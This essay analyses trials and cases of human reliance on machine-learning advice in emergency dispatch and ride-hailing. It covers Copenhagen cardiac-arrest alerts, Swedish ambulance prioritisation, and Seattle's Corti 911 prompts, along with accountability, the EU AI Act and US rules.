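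Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, have to recognise a cardiac arrest from what a caller says and talk the caller through chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that recalculates the probability of an arrest every second during a call, using everything said so far. If the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

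Dispatchers could ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The tool did not explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not see which words had triggered one.

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomised 5,242 calls that the software had flagged. In one group the system showed dispatchers the alert, and in the other it recorded the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers did not know a call's group unless they saw an alert. The researchers analysed the 654 calls that met their criteria and that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry confirmed as arrests.

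| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). The reaction times are perhaps more informative, because dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest almost as soon after the model's alert when it was hidden from them as when it was shown.

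Alerts may still help dispatchers, because a rough 95% range for the difference in recognition found in the trial runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8, which includes a useful gain of five points. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, but a gain that large was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests.

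The software flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But dispatchers also recognised many of the arrests it flagged, so the alerts could add little.

### Was it reasonable to ignore the alerts?

Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct. If dispatchers had acted on all of them, they would have found 54 more cardiac arrests: 22 that they missed when the alert was shown and 32 that they missed when it was hidden. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac-arrest responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest found.

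The 17.8% figure overstates the accuracy of the ignored alerts. Dispatchers already sent a full response to about two-thirds of the calls with false alerts, presumably because those calls sounded serious. That left 1,519 false alerts and 54 true ones that could have changed a decision. Only 3.4% of these were true, so dispatchers who did not think the patient was in cardiac arrest were right about 97% of the time.

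A service might still want dispatchers to follow every alert, because missing an arrest is much worse than sending a vehicle unnecessarily. If recognising an arrest raises the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, recognising the 54 extra arrests would mean 2.7 more survivors. Following every alert would then save lives overall unless more than about one in 560 of the unnecessary responses led to a death elsewhere. The extra responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, or about three a day, though physician-staffed vehicles are probably scarcer.

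A dispatcher could reasonably doubt an alert even though the service had good reason to tell dispatchers to act on it. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of compliance and say they should have trained dispatchers more. Training could increase compliance but would not make the alerts more accurate. The researchers also recommend reducing false alerts, which seems the better remedy because it would give dispatchers more reason to comply.

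### What the trial could not measure

The servers were too small for the workload, and the software missed 57,081 of the 226,130 calls received during the trial, or about a quarter. The failures were spread evenly, so they did not favour either group. But they matter to buyers because software that flags 85% of cardiac arrests in the three-quarters of calls it processes would flag only about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers recognised by themselves.

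The researchers excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls after randomising them. Of these, 4,283 were false alerts, and most of the rest were cases such as repeat calls, calls from the police and arrests where someone had already started CPR. The comparison between real arrests is probably still fair, because an alert is unlikely to affect whether the registry confirms an arrest. However, the main result can't show whether false alerts made dispatchers send responses they otherwise wouldn't have. That would require comparing the false-alert calls in the two groups, but the figure of 1,519 combines them.

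The trial also provides little evidence about omission errors, since it did not randomise calls that the software failed to flag. Dispatchers had no reason to find a missing alert reassuring during the trial, because it could mean that the software had detected no sign of cardiac arrest, that the system had hidden an alert, or that a server was down. In everyday use, with every alert visible and the servers working, dispatchers might start to treat a missing alert as evidence that the patient was not in cardiac arrest. That evidence would be poor, because the software misses 15% of arrests.

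Blomberg and colleagues describe the exclusions as predefined, but they registered the trial in August 2019, 11 months after it began. The study protocol, *Randomized clinical trial of machine learning assisted recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2019), has the same date, so outsiders can't easily confirm what the researchers had decided beforehand.

### Swedish dispatchers followed the advice more often

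Trials of this kind remain rare. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a review of published studies, found few prospective evaluations in dispatch and named the Copenhagen trial as an exception. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) have since reported a trial at two Swedish centres in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, and its result differed from that of the Copenhagen trial.

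Dispatchers use the tool when at least two non-urgent patients are waiting and a single ambulance becomes free. The dispatcher selects the patients on screen and presses a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marks the patient with the highest predicted risk. In every case, the dispatcher talks to the nurses who took the calls, then decides. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later gave the highest score on a standard warning scale, or if the patients had equal scores.

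Across 1,245 situations split between two groups, dispatchers with the tool chose correctly 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those without it. Random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers with the tool sent the ambulance to the patient the model ranked highest in 80.9% of cases, while those without it happened to choose the same patient in 54.0%. The advice therefore changed about 27 decisions in every 100, for a net gain of about six correct decisions.

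In an analysis added after the trial, Spangler and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had always followed the model, 72.2% of decisions would have been correct, 3.9 percentage points more than in the trial. Dispatchers overrode the model in 19.1% of cases, and in those cases the model's choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

These figures also imply that dispatchers followed at least 45% of the model's wrong recommendations. The model chose wrongly in 27.8% of situations, and dispatchers overrode it in 19.1%. At least 3.9 points of that 19.1% were rejections of a correct choice, so dispatchers rejected a wrong choice in at most 15.2% of situations and followed one in at least 12.6%. Much of this may not have been automation bias, because a dispatcher often cannot know which of two patients will turn out to be sicker.

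The tool also displayed its confidence, with a red mark for high and orange for low. Always following the advice would have been correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Dispatchers followed it about equally often in both, at 81.7% and 80.3%. They trusted the model more than dispatchers in Copenhagen seem to have, but did not adjust their trust to how likely it was to be right.

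The tool roughly halved the median time from selecting the patients to sending an ambulance, from 202 to 96 seconds, although the researchers had not planned to analyse speed. The advice may have helped dispatchers settle difficult cases quickly, or they may have thought less about them. Dispatchers also made more correct decisions with the tool, which suggests that any loss of thought did no harm on balance.

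The main result is also fragile. Its P value was .047, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can make the result non-significant. They stopped before reaching their target of 1,500 situations because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. They also excluded 350 comparisons in which no ambulance left before the next comparison of the same patients. The system had first assigned 200 of these to the group without advice, which suggests that some dispatchers repeated the comparison in the hope of seeing the advice.

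The difference from Copenhagen probably has a lot to do with how much following the advice required. In Sweden, the dispatcher had asked for help choosing a destination for an ambulance that was about to leave anyway. In Copenhagen, an unrequested alert interrupted a call, and accepting it meant sending two more vehicles on a suspicion that was usually false.

There seem to be no comparable trials of emergency managers. The nearest evidence is from the 2024 hurricanes, when practitioners largely ignored roads that a model labelled clear. Unless they had other reasons to think those roads were passable, they risked omission errors, such as missing a blocked road that the model had labelled clear.

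### What drivers do with repositioning advice

Following advice to relocate uses a driver's fuel and time, and it may serve the platform's goals better than the driver's own. *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2022) notes that most research on repositioning nevertheless assumes full compliance. Researchers can't test that assumption with public trip records because the records don't show where drivers go without a passenger.

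In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the introduction of repositioning recommendations on a large Asian ride-hailing platform. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it contradicted their own experience of that place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else.

Advice meant to spread cars out can fail when drivers copy each other. A driver who distrusts the recommendation because others have gathered elsewhere, and follows them, ends up in the queue it was supposed to help him avoid.

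A driver who has worked at a harbour for years may know about a closed road or a ferry timetable that the model doesn't account for, though a few bad evenings there are a small sample for judging its advice. In a study of taxi drivers in Japan, only less skilled drivers gained from demand forecasts, so a skilled driver who ignored them may have lost nothing.

Calling a driver's refusal "aversion" also implies that he should have followed the advice. This platform's recommendations were meant to make the whole system more efficient, which can conflict with a driver's own interests. In the earlier example of the stadium and the station, the best plan for the fleet cost one driver $2. If he refuses to go to the station, his reliance on the model is appropriate for his own purposes but not for the platform's.

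Other studies ask drivers what they would do. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *i-Rebalance*, ordered rides from DiDi and interviewed 99 of the drivers who arrived. Each driver imagined sitting in an empty car at the centre of a map, ranked the nine nearest squares by preference, and then accepted or rejected recommendations with different expected incomes. The researchers fitted the answers with

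P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −1.31 − 0.44*r* + 0.29*m* + 2.17*o*

Here *r* is the driver's ranking of the recommended square, *m* is the expected income in yuan, and *o* is how often the driver says he follows the platform's instructions. If the expected income is 10 yuan, a driver who says he follows half of them has a 90% chance of accepting his favourite square and a 22% chance of accepting his least favourite. At 16 yuan, the chance for his least favourite rises to 61%. About 1.5 yuan of extra expected income offsets each step down his ranking.

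A survey of 576 American drivers also found that surge fares attract drivers to an area and that distance deters them. The direction of these effects is believable, but their size may differ on the road, because drivers in the interviews were parked, spent no fuel, and could treat the expected income as certain.

Chen and colleagues then used their formula to simulate drivers, and report that personalised recommendations raised acceptance by 38.07% and total driver income by 9.97%. They trained and tested the system on drivers simulated with this formula, and no real driver received its recommendations. Real compliance may be much lower, as it was in the Singapore guidance-app trial, even though the researchers there paid drivers to take part.

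### Modelling trust that rises and falls

A driver who follows a recommendation and finds no passenger may be less willing to follow the next one. Brar, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty*, estimate a driver's chance of following a recommendation as

trust = α / (α + β)

When the driver follows a recommendation, α rises if he gets a passenger and β rises if he stays idle. Suppose α is 3 and β is 2, so trust, α / (α + β), is 60%, and each result adds 1. A failure lowers trust to 50%, and a success after that raises it only to 57%.

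If successes and failures count equally, trust eventually settles at the success rate. When six recommendations in ten lead to a passenger, the driver ends up following 60% of them. If each failure counts twice as much as a success, his trust settles at 43% with the same advice. Trust can also recover slowly because it changes only when the driver follows a recommendation, so a driver who follows one in ten has few chances to discover that the model has improved.

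A platform can't easily send the right number of cars when only some drivers follow its advice. Suppose it needs ten cars at the harbour and advises ten drivers to go there. Each has a 60% chance of following the advice, and those who don't follow it each have a 10% chance of going there anyway. Each driver is 64% likely to arrive, so the platform can expect only 6.4 cars. If it advises 16 drivers, it can expect about ten, but the actual number will often be off by two or more. If 13 come, three will find no passengers and will trust the next recommendation less.

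To reduce this uncertainty, Brar and colleagues' program favours drivers whose response is easy to predict, and destinations that drivers are likely to choose for themselves. The researchers simulated 3,000 taxis in Manhattan, with initial levels of trust based on the answers the DiDi drivers gave to Chen and colleagues. The table shows how many more requests drivers served under each method than when they received no advice and followed their own preferences.

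| Method | Trust stays fixed | Trust changes with results |
|---|---|---|
| Send drivers to the busiest areas | −33,615 | +2,073 |
| Best existing method | +148,253 | +160,148 |
| Brar and colleagues' program | +188,977 | +202,947 |

Sending simulated drivers to the busiest areas was worse than giving them no advice, as long as they kept following it. When their trust could fall, the advice did no harm, presumably because they learned to ignore it. Good advice worked better when trust could grow. The effect of partial compliance therefore depends on the quality of the advice, as Haferkamp and colleagues' Manhattan simulation also suggested.

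Brar and colleagues report a 26.72% improvement in served demand. That is how much larger one gain in the right-hand column (202,947) is than the other (160,148), so the percentage increase in total rides must be smaller. The results also depend on an assumed rule for how trust changes, which the researchers did not check against how real drivers behaved after a failed recommendation.

### What a person needs to correct a model

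To correct a model, a person needs information that the model lacks. Suppose a dispatcher gets a cardiac arrest alert that has a 17.8% chance of being correct and asks whether the patient is breathing normally. If callers answer yes in 10% of arrests and 70% of other cases (invented figures), a yes lowers the chance of an arrest to 3% and a no raises it to 39%. This works only if the answer is new. If the caller had already described the patient's breathing, the software would have used those words to produce the alert, and the dispatcher would be counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, if two damage maps come from the same satellite image, their agreement gives an emergency manager little extra evidence that either is correct.

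Checking also takes time. In the Copenhagen trial, the software flagged arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them, so a dispatcher who spent 20 seconds checking an alert would have lost that lead. One short question may be worth the delay, but a long review is not. By contrast, a manager choosing which districts to search has time to phone a fire station in each of them first.

The dispatcher in the breathing example also had to know that 17.8% of alerts were true, to have a starting estimate that the new evidence could adjust. An overall error rate can still mislead, since only 3.4% of the alerts that dispatchers doubted in Copenhagen were true. Staff need plainly stated figures for situations they can recognise. Telling the Swedish dispatchers that the red mark had been right 79% of the time and the orange one 67% might have influenced them more than the colours did, although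 those figures were not available until after the trial.

Drivers have trouble working out for themselves how often the map is wrong. A driver who follows the map and waits 40 minutes remembers the failure, but he can't see what he would have earned by staying where he was. If he ignores the map, he never finds out whether it was right. A platform could tell him how often drivers who went to similar zones found a passenger within 15 minutes.

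People must be free to disagree with a model's advice without penalty, but blame often falls unevenly. A dispatcher who ignores an alert will have to explain that decision if the patient dies, while one who sends an unnecessary ambulance can point to the alert. Over time, people learn to follow advice they think is wrong. Penalising drivers who decline recommendations also discourages refusals, which are one of the few signs a platform has that a recommendation was bad.

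The Swedish dispatchers could override the model, but their overrides made decisions worse on average. A service can check whether its own staff's overrides are doing the same by recording each one, the reason for it and what happened to the patient. If staff are right more often than the model when they cite a road closure, the service should keep allowing those overrides and try to add road closures to the model. If they are right less often when they cite a general impression of the caller, the service has good reason to follow the model in those cases.

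## Who answers for emergency decisions made with a model

A service can use records of overrides to check whether its dispatchers improve on a model's advice, but those records don't determine who should be held responsible when a patient dies after a dispatcher followed or rejected that advice. Agencies usually say that the dispatcher made the decision. Seattle's fire chief told the city council this in September 2026, after a newspaper revealed that software had been prompting 911 dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse on the phone.

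### Explanation, liability and blame

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a supervisor, a council or a court. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question and judge them, and they may face consequences. Anyone looking into a late ambulance can therefore ask who has to explain the delay, to whom, about which decision, and what can happen to them.

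Accountability is weak if any of these parts is missing. For example, a fire chief may face few consequences after answering questions from a council that can't change his contracts, and a company may pay to settle a lawsuit without explaining anything.

Legal liability is narrower. A court asks whether someone owed the patient a duty, breached it and caused harm as a result, and the remedy is usually money. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. A dispatcher who followed a wrong prompt with no reason to doubt it may deserve no blame and owe no damages. The dispatcher should still have to explain the decision, because that explanation may be how the agency learns that the prompt was wrong.

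### Does the dispatcher control the outcome?

The usual defence of decision support has three premises:

1. The software only advises, and a person takes the final decision.
2. Whoever takes the final decision controls the outcome.
3. Whoever controls the outcome answers for it.

It follows that the dispatcher answers for what happens to the caller. The first premise is true of most systems described here, at least formally, and the third is reasonable, but the second is weak.

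In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish criticized the way people are blamed for failures in systems they only partly controlled. She called such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame. A light on their control panel had gone out when the plant signaled a valve to close, even though the valve had stuck open. The operators had the final say over what to do next, but they had to rely on the information that the panel's designers had chosen to show them.

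A dispatcher is in a similar position. He doesn't choose when a prompt appears or how many seconds he has to weigh it, and he has no say in what happens to callers after he transfers them.

The Swedish ambulance trial gives a rough measure of how much a model's advice influences dispatchers. They agreed with the model's choice in 54.0% of cases without seeing its advice and in 80.9% when they saw it. If the advice never pushed anyone away from the model's choice, it produced about a third of the decisions that agreed with it. The dispatcher made the final decision every time, but in those cases the patient got the ambulance because the service had installed the software. Nobody can tell from a single case whether the advice changed the decision.

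In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of human oversight works, then submit both to public review.

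The evidence from dispatch only partly supports Green. The Swedish dispatchers' overrides made decisions worse on average, as he would expect, but the dispatchers still chose better with the tool than without it. Those results are a reason to test oversight before relying on it, but they don't show that a service would do better without people or without software.

### Would shared responsibility make people careless?

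Dispatchers may take less care if somebody else answers for their mistakes. If a caller is struggling for breath and the software suggests a transfer to the nurse, a dispatcher who expects only the vendor to answer for a mistake has less reason to act on what he hears instead of following the suggestion. Organisations can also avoid responsibility by blaming one another. When many people contribute to a decision, each can blame the others, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

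This worry is a good reason to leave some responsibility with the dispatcher, but not all of it. Sharing responsibility doesn't have to reduce anyone's part in it. A dispatcher can be fully responsible for ignoring what he heard while his agency is fully responsible for buying software it never tested. Holding only him responsible also makes the agency careless, since it loses less when its purchase goes wrong.

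Harsh penalties can also lead people to hide mistakes. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. An ambulance service could treat honest errors the same way and still discipline a dispatcher who skips required questions or ignores an obvious emergency.

### Seattle's prompts on 911 calls

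In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the Fire Department that experimenting with AI on 911 medical calls would pose equity risks. She recommended ways to reduce them, including a plan to share details with the public. Her advice apparently had almost no effect, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a November 2026 Seattle Times investigation. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race.

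Her concern about accents was realistic. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five large companies' transcription systems and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. These figures show why a city would want to test such software on its own callers. They don't measure the bias of Seattle's software, which came from a different company, Corti, and newer systems may do better.

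The Fire Department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti, a Danish company, in 2019, and rebuilt its call-taking process with Corti's software around then. The department says it first used the AI only to check completed calls, because staff could review just a small percentage of them. This account comes from the original Seattle Times report, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

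The department next added a nurse line in 2022, transferring callers with minor problems to nurses in Texas who work for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send an Uber to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. The department expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). The department also changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by a nurse no longer had to arrive within a set time, and the city stopped tracking how long they took.

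That year Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 with knee pain so severe that she couldn't stand. The department transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than ten hours for an ambulance despite calling back several times. She later died without receiving care, according to her estate, which sued the city and AMR. AMR settled the case in the summer of 2026.

In December 2023 the department turned on live prompts. Corti's software now analyses every 911 medical call and shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer when the call appears suitable for the nurse line. In a 2024 news release, Corti credited the technology with a 50% increase in transfers. The department later corrected the figure to 32%.

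If the prompts caused the whole increase, about a quarter of transfers (32 of every 132) would not have happened without them. That would be roughly 2,900 callers a year, based on the department's 2022 estimate of nurse-line traffic. The true number could be lower, because the chief says calls were also rising rapidly. But if the technology drove the increase, it is hard to argue that only the dispatchers controlled who went to the nurse.

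According to the department's dates, Hogan's call came before the software began giving live prompts. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, links the software to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. If that lawsuit is Hogan's, the entry conflicts with the department's dates. Corti's chief executive has added to the confusion by writing that AI has given dispatchers in cities like Seattle real-time support since 2019. Logs showing which features were running in 2022 would resolve the discrepancy.

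### What the city disclosed, and the department's defence

The department confirmed the prompts in late May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking about them, and the newspaper published its report on 14 June. Callers had received no notice. The department had no figures to share on whether the prompts helped or harmed patients. It couldn't describe its current contracts with Corti, but put the total cost at about $260,000 a year. The city had not reviewed the prompts under its surveillance ordinance, which covers technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice.

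The relationship with Corti was public. The company advertised its work in Seattle, the department gave demonstrations to visitors from Dallas and Taiwan, and an Urbanist article on the city's AI pilots mentioned Corti as a tool for analysing non-emergency calls. But someone calling about chest pain would not have learned from any of this that software was helping to decide where the call went.

In its defence, the department says it has taken a conservative approach and its dispatchers decide every call under its own protocols. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that "the dispatcher still has the ultimate authority" and that nobody penalises dispatchers for ignoring a prompt. Chief Harold Scoggins told the council that the city had a limited number of units to send. Corti says it is not allowed to use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers.

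Some evidence supports this defence. The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at similar rates, but their rates continued to differ. The rates would probably have converged if dispatchers had accepted every prompt, so dispatchers do seem to be using their own judgement. The differences also mean that a caller's chance of getting an ambulance still depends partly on who answers the phone.

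The defence is weaker on what happens after a transfer. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, reports that councilmember Bob Kettle pressed Scoggins on the missing records of waiting times. Scoggins replied that tracking those calls was up to AMR because "they are now out of our system". The department therefore holds its dispatchers responsible for transfers whose results neither the department nor the dispatchers can see. A dispatcher who transfers the wrong caller may never find out about the mistake or learn from it.

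| Who | What they decided | Who can question them | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | To transfer this caller | The Fire Department | Discipline or retraining, but no penalty for ignoring a prompt |
| Fire Department | To use the prompts and to drop the time limit for ambulances ordered by nurses | The mayor and the council | Political pressure or a lawsuit |
| AMR | How soon to send an ambulance that a nurse has ordered | The Fire Department and the courts | No contract penalty for lateness, but possible damages |
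| Corti | Which calls trigger a prompt | The Fire Department | Loss of the contract |

The council has struggled to impose any consequence. Kettle wants the city to track waits for these ambulances and consider a time limit, as some other cities with nurse lines already do. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to the change. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked for it.

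The University of Washington is evaluating the prompts. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary made partly with AI tools, reports that the evaluation had no published results or timetable by November, and that the mayor's office has promised an early 2027 update on all the city's uses of AI. Some experts want the department to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation is complete.

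Tracking the waits seems more urgent than suspending the prompts. If the prompts account for at most a quarter of transfers, turning them off would leave at least three-quarters of these patients on the nurse line with no limit on how long an ambulance can take. The department could also hide the prompts on a random half of calls, as the Copenhagen researchers did, which would halve any harm while producing the evidence the city lacks. If 0.5% of transferred callers turn out to have an urgent condition, evaluators would need about 4,700 transfers in each group, or roughly a year's worth in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the prompts had doubled this share. They would also need the missing records to find out what happened to each patient.

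The city has reviewed less risky uses of Corti more thoroughly. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a six-month pilot in which another Corti product transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. Paramedics tell patients about the transcription and turn it off if a patient objects. They check the transcript against their own notes, then check the software's summary of it. Those notes are an independent record of what the patient said, and a dispatcher deciding in seconds has no comparable record. The city published the assessment on 31 August 2026, about a week before the council meeting, and it doesn't cover the 911 prompts.

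### Emergency calls under the EU's AI Act

A European ambulance service that used the same prompts would face specific duties under the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems meant to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which here would be Corti. It must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, and build in automatic logging. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. The deployer, here the ambulance service, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene, monitor the system, and keep the logs. It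 must also tell people that it uses such a system in decisions about them. A deployer that is a public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that wrongly diverted callers deserve something close to this. If the system contributes to a death or serious harm to someone's health, the provider must report the incident to the authorities.

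None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product rules, which can include medical devices. The original date for emergency systems was 2 August 2026. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. The delay gives vendors time to work with late technical standards, but callers must wait for the protections while services keep using the software.

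The Act exempts a listed system from the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence decisions. A vendor might argue that its product qualifies because it only advises, but this would be hard to claim for prompts that the vendor credits with a large rise in transfers.

The Act is less clear about other systems:

| System | Is it likely to be high-risk? | Reason |
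|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks two waiting patients | Yes | It sets priorities for dispatch |
| Model that only chooses where ambulances wait | Probably not | No one has called yet, so it neither assesses a call nor dispatches a vehicle |
| Model that moves ambulances as calls arrive and recommends which one to send | Yes | It takes part in dispatch |
| Damage map sold to direct rescue crews | Probably | It helps to set priorities for sending them |
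| The same map sold to insurers | Probably not under this provision | It has a different intended purpose |

The second row leaves a gap because a placement model can move a remote valley's only ambulance elsewhere without assessing a call. A regulator could argue that such a model sets priorities in advance, but that stretches the wording. The damage map fits the wording more easily because the part on dispatch priorities doesn't require a call.

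Classification depends partly on the provider's stated purpose, so two companies could describe similar maps differently. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people. ShakeCast relies on thresholds set by a bridge's owner, so the Act might not cover it, even though it would cover a neural network that ranks the same bridges for rescuers.

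The Act also would not guarantee a penalty for every failure. Companies that breach their high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. Each member state decides whether to fine its public authorities, so a public ambulance service might not be fined at all.

### American rules and city agencies

The Act doesn't protect callers in Seattle. But Corti may have to prepare the documents it requires to sell similar software in Europe, and Seattle could demand copies in its next contract.

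The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance, train the people who oversee it, and offer people it harms a way to appeal. The memorandum presumes that AI performing safety-critical functions in emergency services is high-impact. A federal disaster agency would therefore have to consider these rules before relying on a damage map, but they don't bind Seattle's Fire Department.

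Even a federal agency's duty to apply the safeguards depends largely on whether the system's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. A ranked list that determines which bridge an engineer visits first probably is. An agency could argue that a pop-up reminding a dispatcher about the nurse line is not, and that it can skip the safeguards because the dispatcher makes the final decision.

Federal civil rights law can apply to cities through the federal funding they receive. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that bars federally funded health programmes from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule could apply to a fire department that receives federal health money. It also requires programmes to look for tools that use measures of traits such as race or disability as inputs. That search might miss software that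 analyses callers' voices, because no one enters the caller's race or disability, even though an accent or a speech impairment can still affect the result.

Cities can also be sued in state court. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), a woman sued after she called 911 about her husband's heart attack and crews first went to the wrong building. The Washington Supreme Court allowed the negligence claim to proceed, rejecting the city's argument that it owed a duty only to the general public. A caller whom a dispatcher wrongly transferred could try a similar claim, but she would have to know that something had gone wrong and show that it caused her injury, which is difficult if nobody tells her about the prompt.

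That leaves much to local rules. Seattle already has a suitable review process for some technology, and the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Surveillance Impact Report* (2026) on its aerial equipment includes a racial-equity worksheet. The city could require the same review for software that influences emergency care, whether or not it legally counts as surveillance.

### Dividing the duties in one incident

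A hypothetical case shows how the duties can divide. At 2:02 p.m. a man with a strong accent calls 911. He says he has fallen, his hip hurts, and his left arm has been weak since 12:30. The software's transcript omits the weakness in his arm, and a prompt suggests transferring him to the nurse line. The department's protocol requires three questions about stroke before any transfer, but the dispatcher asks only one before transferring him.

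The nurse orders an ambulance, which arrives at 5:12. The man has had a stroke. Doctors can usually give clot-dissolving drugs only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms, and that limit passed at 5:00. An ambulance that arrived by 2:20 would have left more than two and a half hours to reach hospital and start treatment.

An investigation then finds that the vendor had updated the software nine days earlier and that the vendor's own tests had shown more errors for strong accents. The department had never asked for those results. The supervisor's monthly figures showed that dispatchers asked all three stroke questions in 90% of ordinary transfers but 60% of transfers that followed a prompt.

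| Who | Duty | Failure in this case | Who should demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Test the software on different groups of callers, and report its limits and updates | It didn't disclose the errors with accents | The department, and a regulator if there is one |
| Agency | Decide whether the software is safe to use, and protect callers when it fails | It didn't ask for test results or limit the wait for an ambulance | The council, the courts and the patient |
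| Supervisor | Watch for patterns across calls and correct them | He didn't act on the missing questions | The agency's leaders |
| Dispatcher | Follow the protocol and act on what the caller says | He skipped two questions and missed the weak arm | The supervisor |

Each of the four could have prevented the harm, so none is excused by the others' errors, and it would be a mistake to divide 100% of the responsibility among them. An accurate transcript might have prevented the prompt, and the two missing questions might have revealed the stroke. A 30-minute limit on the ambulance would probably have saved the treatment even with every other error.

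The consequences should differ, though. The dispatcher broke a clear rule, but his colleagues also broke it in 40% of prompted transfers, which suggests a problem with the prompts, the training or the workload. Retraining seems fair for him unless he has ignored earlier warnings. The supervisor should explain why he let the pattern continue. The vendor should correct the fault, and compensate the agency if it concealed a known risk. The agency bears the most responsibility because only it could have refused the software, demanded the tests and limited the wait.

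If the man had never mentioned his arm and had answered all three questions reassuringly, the dispatcher would have to explain the call but would not deserve discipline. The other three failures would remain. Under the final-decision argument, the dispatcher would still be the one to answer for the outcome.

### Records that can reconstruct a decision

Investigators could reach these conclusions only if the service had kept the right records, with times accurate to the second.

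| Record | What it contains in this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The update from nine days earlier and the threshold for a prompt | Whether the update introduced the error |
| Input | The call audio and the software's transcript | Whether the transcript left out something the caller said |
| Advice | The suggested transfer, its score and the time it appeared | Whether the dispatcher saw it before deciding |
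| Action | One stroke question, then a transfer | Whether the dispatcher followed the protocol |
| Reason for any override | None, because he accepted the prompt | Why a dispatcher rejected the advice |
| Outcome | Ambulance arrival at 5:12 and the hospital's diagnosis | Whether the decision delayed necessary care |

The audio and the transcript have to stay together. An investigator who read only the transcript would conclude that the man never mentioned his arm, and one who heard only the audio might blame the dispatcher for missing it and never discover that the software had missed it too.

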